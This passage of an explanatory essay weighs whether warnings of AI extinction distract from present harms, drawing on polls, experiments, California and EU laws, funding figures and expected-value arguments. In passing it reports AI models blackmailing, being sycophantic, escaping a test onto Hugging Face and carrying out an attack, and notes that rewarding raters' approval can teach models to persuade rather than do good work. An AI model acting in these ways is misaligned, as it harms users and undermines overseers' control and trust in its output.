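The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment people also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms.

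The fall of 0.42 in the May experiment is the main exception. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects existed, about three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After the researchers corrected for this, the fall had a P value of 0.051, just above the 5 per cent threshold. The larger June experiment found a slight rise instead. Its P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely among the Americans in June. However, half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June result doesn't rule out an effect in Britain.

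The experiments are good evidence that people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about present harms. But participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics are concerned about years of news coverage. A person can also rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but newspapers and parliaments have to choose which to focus on. Richards and colleagues stressed this when they wrote that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

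Imagine a parliamentary committee that holds 20 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it might give 8 of the 20 to catastrophic risks, which leaves 12 for present harms. Or it might decide that AI matters more than it had thought and hold 35 hearings, with 8 on catastrophic risks and 27 on present harms. The committee's members could be just as worried about present harms in both cases, so a survey of their opinions wouldn't show which had happened. To find out, researchers would need to follow budgets, news coverage and legislation over time.

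### What people told pollsters in 2026

Fears of extinction had become much more prominent by 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned on CNN that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that AI poses many real risks but complained that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse.

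That month, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

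Fear of extinction may have grown since 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in various polls that year, around 60 per cent of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. But the polls asked different questions, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the change, and the 2026 figure may partly reflect news from the month it was taken.

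Concern about present harms was already high in 2025. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried that it could stir up political chaos, so many people must have held both worries.

Worry doesn't necessarily lead to political pressure, though. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment when asked to compare problems. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the UK summit, then rose in late August 2025 when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. There was no sign in these searches that warnings of extinction had taken over public attention by then.

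### What legislators have done

California is a useful test because its governor signed laws on both kinds of risk within two weeks of each other. SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 243, signed on 13 October, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, at least every three hours. People harmed by violations of SB 243 can sue.

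The two laws are good evidence that legislators can deal with more than one kind of risk at a time. Newsom's earlier veto suggests that laws on catastrophic risk face some of the same opposition as laws on present harms, since he was worried about the cost to companies.

The European Union has also legislated on both. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The Act also addresses the sort of present harm that Hanna and Bender had in mind. On 2 December 2026 it began to ban apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

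However, a critic could point out that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People who face discrimination by these systems will have to wait for the Act's protections, while the rules for the most powerful models already apply. But the Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and businesses had complained about the burden. Those complaints are a good reason to worry about industry pressure, but they aren't evidence that talk of extinction caused the delay.

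We can't tell from these laws what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. California might have passed a stricter law on companion chatbots, or general alarm about AI might have helped SB 243 pass. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said in response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper that he had been wrong. He thought talk of extinction had distracted neither individuals nor the groups that campaign for laws. In his view, campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risks had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

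### Money and researchers

The few available funding figures don't show that organisations concerned with present harms lost money when extinction became a popular subject. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. It gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on efforts focused on present harms.

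These figures are old, cover only a few funders and may reflect decisions made before the warnings of 2023. They also don't show whether present harms' share of funding fell. Suppose funders spend $10 million a year on each kind of risk, then raise spending on present harms to $12 million and spending on extinction to $40 million. Present harms receive $2 million more, but their share of the total falls from 50 to 23 per cent. Critics would see distraction if the extra $30 million could otherwise have gone to present harms, but not if the donors would otherwise have spent it on malaria.

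Researchers have divided into an AI ethics community, which mostly studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of existing systems, and an AI safety community, which mostly studies robustness, deception and loss of control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on these subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,959 as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety and 609 as covering both.

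Among authors with at least two papers, about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of co-authors linked only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each community in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the community labels at random.

The 83 per cent figure overstates how separate the communities are, because 51 per cent of the same authors had written papers that matched keywords from both subjects. The near-equal number of papers also makes it unlikely that safety research has displaced ethics research at these conferences. But much of the work that Roytburg and Miller count as safety research is about today's models and has no direct connection with extinction. The number of papers is also a poor measure of staff numbers, since companies employ many safety researchers who don't publish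 all their work.

Safety and ethics researchers can work separately without either group distracting from the other's concerns, much as heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together but don't take each other's patients. Working separately does make it easier to miss shared solutions. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that ethics researchers could use interpretability methods from safety research to look for bias inside models.

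### Whether present harms distract from extinction

Some people who worry about extinction argue the reverse, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. They fear that if the public thinks the problem with AI is biased hiring software or rude chatbots, governments will fix those and let companies keep building more dangerous systems. Researchers could also spend years on methods that make today's models behave well but won't work on more capable ones. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but their article assesses whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, not the reverse.

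Trippenbach and colleagues provide some relevant evidence, although they see it as an opportunity. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking from four messages the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

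Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't check any of them.

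With only three messages per theme, the wording of each could also matter a good deal. One message about an AI therapist did badly enough to lower the whole mental health theme's score. Without it, people picked that theme's messages as the most persuasive about as often as the least. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher, and Americans might answer differently after the warnings of 2026. The test also recorded which messages people said would move them, not whether they signed anything.

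Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce the most extreme risks, and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for regulating AI. This could work if the resulting laws covered both kinds of harm, for example by requiring companies to test their models before release and report what goes wrong. But a parent moved by a story about a teenager's suicide will probably ask for a law like SB 243, which does nothing to slow the automation of AI research. Campaigners could then win public support without getting the law they wanted.

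## How to divide effort between the two kinds of risk

Campaigners, funders and governments have to decide how much to spend on each kind of risk, even if they agree that both are serious and even if talk of one doesn't distract from the other. A common way to compare the risks is by expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

### Multiplying probability by harm

Imagine that one programme would certainly save 1,000 lives, and that another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the second programme would save 8,000 of them in expectation:

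8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

The second programme is eight times as good on these figures, even if we ignore everyone who hasn't been born yet. Bostrom counts those people too. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could live full lives on it. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, would then be worth

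10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humanity. He suggests a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers this only as a rule of thumb and accepts that people have other moral aims. The calculation assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway.

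### Objections to the calculation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody knows the probability of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they point out that insurers can learn from past car accidents and astronomers can model asteroids, but people forecasting extinction from AI have no similar past events to learn from and no reliable model. As a result, the forecasters' estimates vary enormously.

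A good track record doesn't show whose estimate of a rare disaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which was better. The second forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of one-in-a-million disasters ten thousandfold without anyone noticing.

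A reader replied that people who can't estimate the risk can't be sure that strong restrictions are unnecessary either. How much the uncertainty matters depends on whether future people count. If the extinction programme above were 100 times less effective than hoped, it would save only 80 living people in expectation, fewer than the 1,000 saved by the other programme. On Bostrom's figures, which include future people, the same error would cut the expected number of lives saved from 100 million to 1 million, still far more than 1,000.

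Many people distrust an argument that holds despite almost any error in its probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, which holds that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs everything else. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this sort of reasoning is surprisingly hard to reject. In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. She accepts this and every later offer, each of which gives ten times as many years with 99.9 per cent of the previous probability. Every swap looks worthwhile, but she dies that night because 50,000 of them have reduced her chance of getting any extra years to less than one in 10²¹.

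She can avoid this result by turning down some swap, but then she refuses an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny drop in probability. The only other way to avoid it is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness and timidity both implausible, and aren't inclined to give up the principle about A, B and C either. The story is therefore a problem for every theory, including those that reject Bostrom's conclusion.

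It also matters whether the tiny probability is that of extinction or that of one's own effort preventing it. A government that thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction isn't making Pascal's wager if it funds a large effort to halve that chance. A donor is much closer to making one if their gift lowers the chance by one in a trillion and they justify it by the 10¹⁶ people who might live.

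*High risk, low reward* accepts expected value but questions how much future we would save by preventing a catastrophe this century. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in every century. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, which includes all later centuries, weighted by the chance of reaching them. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by f × r, so the benefit is

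f × r × (v/r) = f × v

Cutting the risk of extinction this century by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk started at 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because if humanity survives a very dangerous century, it will probably die out in one of the next few. That is still a large benefit, but other good causes can compete with it.

Reducing existential risk regains its astronomical value if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is then worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 centuries. So Bostrom's argument needs a reason to expect that humanity will become much safer and stay that way. *High risk, low reward* finds the case for expecting this weak.

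Some philosophers object to always choosing the option that saves the most lives in expectation. Suppose a company can either help a teenager who will almost certainly die by suicide without its help, or lower the risk of death for each of 2 million users by one in a million. The second option saves two lives in expectation, but many people think the company should help the teenager. The company would find it much harder to justify a near-certain death to the teenager than a one-in-a-million risk to any other user.

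Contractualism bases morality on what can be justified to each individual. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this theory is largely incompatible with giving priority to the very far future. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran finds a similar conflict between that priority and the view that many weak claims cannot together outweigh a strong one.

The philosopher Tomi Francis replies that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk of serious harm, even if a few others will then certainly suffer the same harm. That seems right when the numbers are big enough. If the company had a billion users, helping the teenager would lead to about 1,000 other deaths in expectation. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so a 1 per cent risk of it gives each of us a much stronger complaint than a one-in-a-million risk would. The objection is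 therefore stronger against the argument from 10¹⁶ future people than against the argument from 8 billion living ones.

### What the next unit of effort achieves

People who agree that extinction would be the greatest possible loss may still disagree about where the next dollar should go. More money may do little about an enormous problem if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if other funders have already paid for the best projects. Getting chatbots to read the labels on AI-generated images is a small problem by comparison, but the fix seems cheap.

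A simple model separates the size of a problem from the value of more effort. A society has ten units of effort and spends x of them on existential risk and the other 10 − x on mundane risk. The benefits are

Existential: a × ln(1 + x)

Mundane: b × ln(1 + 10 − x)

Here a and b measure how much good each kind of work can do, and the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the last. The first unit spent on existential risk yields about 0.69a, and the tenth only about 0.10a. The best split is the one at which moving a little effort either way gains nothing:

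a / (1 + x) = b / (11 − x), so x = (11a − b) / (a + b)

| Size of a compared with b | Units for existential risk | Units for mundane risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 |
| 2 times | 7 | 3 |
| 3 times | 8 | 2 |
| 5 times | 9 | 1 |
| 11 times or more | 10 | 0 |

When a is three times b, the best split gives a total benefit of 7.69b. Putting all the effort into existential risk gives 7.19b, which is 6 per cent less, and an even split gives 7.17b, which is 7 per cent less.

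Once a reaches 11 times b, even the last bit of effort on existential risk does at least as much good as the first bit on mundane risk. The reverse also holds, so someone who puts b at 11 times a should spend everything on mundane risk. Diminishing returns therefore justify a split only when a and b are within a factor of 11 of each other. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures will probably put a at millions of times b, and so can't use diminishing returns to defend a split.

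These limits depend on the shape of the curves, which nobody has measured. If the benefits were a × ln(x) and b × ln(10 − x), the first small amount of effort on either problem would be so valuable that both should always get some.

In this model, a donor's best choice also depends on what others have already spent. Suppose a is three times b, and others have spent nine units on existential risk and none on mundane risk. A tenth unit on existential risk would add 0.29b, while a first unit on mundane risk would add 0.69b. The donor should therefore fund work on mundane risk, even if they think existential risk matters more.

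### Carlini's case for working on both

In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at Anthropic, argues for working on all of AI's harms rather than dividing a fixed amount of effort between them. Carlini compares the people worried about AI to protesters outside a coal power station, where those who live nearby complain about soot and those from further away complain about climate change. Carlini thinks people worried about different harms from AI should work together against those who want to press ahead regardless of the harm. Carlini acknowledges having a financial interest in the success of language models.

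Carlini mainly wants to recruit researchers who now make models more capable, so that neither kind of safety work has to take people from the other. At the 2025 conference where Carlini gave the talk behind the essay, about 80 per cent of papers were about improving language models. Only 10 to 20 per cent related to safety, depending on how generously Carlini counted. If recruitment raised the total in the example from 10 units to 12, the best split when a is three times b would be 9.5 to 2.5, so both kinds of work would receive more effort.

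Carlini also points out that people aren't interchangeable. Carlini, who works on hacking and on attacks that get around models' safeguards, admits to not knowing how to study misalignment effectively or how to think about economics. A clinical psychologist who would make ten times as much progress on emotional dependence as on loss of control should stay with emotional dependence, even if the same amount of progress on loss of control is worth three times as much.

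Money is easier to move than skills, but legal duties restrict how some organisations can spend it. A company that runs a companion chatbot in California can't drop its procedure for suicidal users to spend the money where it might do more good, whereas a charity without such duties can compare causes. A split of 8 to 2 could therefore be right for a society even if almost no organisation in it divided its own work that way.

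Carlini's last reason is that, for now, progress on any harm tends to help with the others. This is plausible for outside testing, but it doesn't always hold. For example, steering Claude towards calm reduced blackmail but increased sycophancy. A company or regulator with a fixed annual budget also has to choose how to divide it.

Carlini's preferred split between the two kinds of work depends on how capable models become. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) places the harms on a single spectrum, from fraudulent emails, which existing models could already write, through mass unemployment to extinction, which would take far more capable models. In November 2025, Carlini thought that progress might stall or that models might soon be able to do almost anything. If sure of a stall, Carlini would have advised against working on the most speculative risks. A year later, METR estimated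 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against a stall. By Carlini's reasoning, catastrophic risks now deserve more effort than they did then, though this reasoning doesn't determine how much more.

Carlini recommends writing if-then statements to decide in advance how to respond to such changes. For example, a foundation could commit to moving a fifth of its budget to work on loss of control if outside testers found that models could do most AI research unaided. Its staff would then find it harder to explain away such a finding.

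### Measures that help with both

A law that makes companies report serious incidents could reveal a series of suicides linked to a chatbot, or an agent that broke out of a test. The EU's AI Act already has such a rule, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the rule has important limitations and urges regulators to interpret it in line with its purpose, so that cases like the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face don't go unreported. Reporting also can't reveal harms that nobody has noticed, and a user who slowly loses touch with friends may never have a specific incident to report.

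Outside testing needs similar rules for both kinds of risk, such as access to the model and legal protection for testers, but the tests differ. One team might simulate months of conversation with a lonely user while another checks whether an agent attacks real websites. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers among the measures that people on both sides of the debate support. As of May 2026, however, they had seen no concrete action on these measures by the US federal government.

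Developers could also rely less on users' immediate approval in post-training. This should reduce sycophancy, and it might help with more dangerous systems. If raters can't check a very capable model's work, rewarding their approval teaches the model to convince them, whether or not the work is good. The benefit for existential risk is less certain, because developers often train agents on automated tests, which don't depend on anyone's approval. Judging advice by how well it worked out would also take longer and require developers to follow users' lives more closely.

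Other measures reduce only one kind of risk. Reminding children to take a break from a chatbot does nothing to prevent a loss of control, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor does little for a lonely user. Such a measure can still be the better choice. If a reporting scheme does 2 units of good on mundane risk and 1 on existential risk, a project that does 4 units of good on existential risk alone for the same price is worth more. Measures that reduce both kinds of risk have a partly political advantage, since people can support them without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

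### When the aims conflict

Carlini gives the example of making every computer chip report what it is computing to a government authority. This would prevent anyone from secretly training a model that might kill everyone, but it would also leave people with little privacy. Carlini considers the measure entirely reasonable if extinction is coming, but extremely heavy-handed otherwise.

Governments could monitor only large data centres, which would intrude less on ordinary people. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that such monitoring becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep control.

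Surveillance could also create an existential risk by helping a dictatorship stay in power forever. Someone who thinks the chip rule would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raise the risk of an equally bad permanent dictatorship by two should oppose the rule on existential grounds alone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a powerful technology, like electricity, whose effects depend on how people and institutions use it. A technology that is "normal" in this sense can still be harmful and unpredictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that the harms of companion chatbots and sycophancy surprised most observers. They see this as a reason to prepare for unforeseen harms.

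Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on making society more resilient. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is running an advertising campaign or a fraud, so they would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the buyer used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call many such policies "no regret" because the policies would be useful however AI develops.

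Some of their other proposals conflict with preventing a loss of control. They favour competition and the release of models that anyone can download, partly so that defenders and independent researchers can use them. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change their policies. They oppose relying on a few companies to keep powerful AI to themselves, because one leak or technical breakthrough could defeat that strategy.

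Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect a system that behaves recklessly to fail in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with more important ones. The Mythos 5 incident counts partly against this expectation, since it came only a month after Anthropic had rated the model's alignment risk as "very low". But cutting off internet access would have prevented the attack, which supports their emphasis on defences outside the model.

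A stronger worry is that resilience may come too late against a threat that leaves no one alive to recover. Measures such as screening DNA orders partly answer this, because they can prevent a catastrophe. Resilience also requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government isn't good at this. Restricting access to models is simpler, but they think it would help for only a few months before others caught up.

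In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their latest position, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give more weight to rapid progress than before. They call for a broad set of defences that includes alignment but makes resilience, the most neglected part, central. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

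### The case for putting extinction first

People who would put extinction first can argue, without relying on 10¹⁶ future lives, that societies learn from most mistakes but not from extinction. A company can withdraw a sycophantic chatbot, and bereaved families can sue. Future generations can't sue or vote, so companies and governments have less reason to protect them, and extra effort on their behalf may achieve more.

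Defenders of this view would put most or all discretionary money and time toward reducing existential risk, but they can still support incident reporting and keeping legal duties to current users. They can also accept diminishing returns, provided they think further work on existential risk would still do more good than work on mundane risks after the best existential-risk projects have funding.

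However, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who care mostly about the far future needn't accept maxipok, because many other interventions rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value.

Putting extinction first also requires projects that make extinction less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development could increase the danger by weakening defenders and concentrating power. If a plan were equally likely to lower the risk by one percentage point or raise it by one, its expected value would be zero, whether 8 billion or 10¹⁶ lives were at stake.
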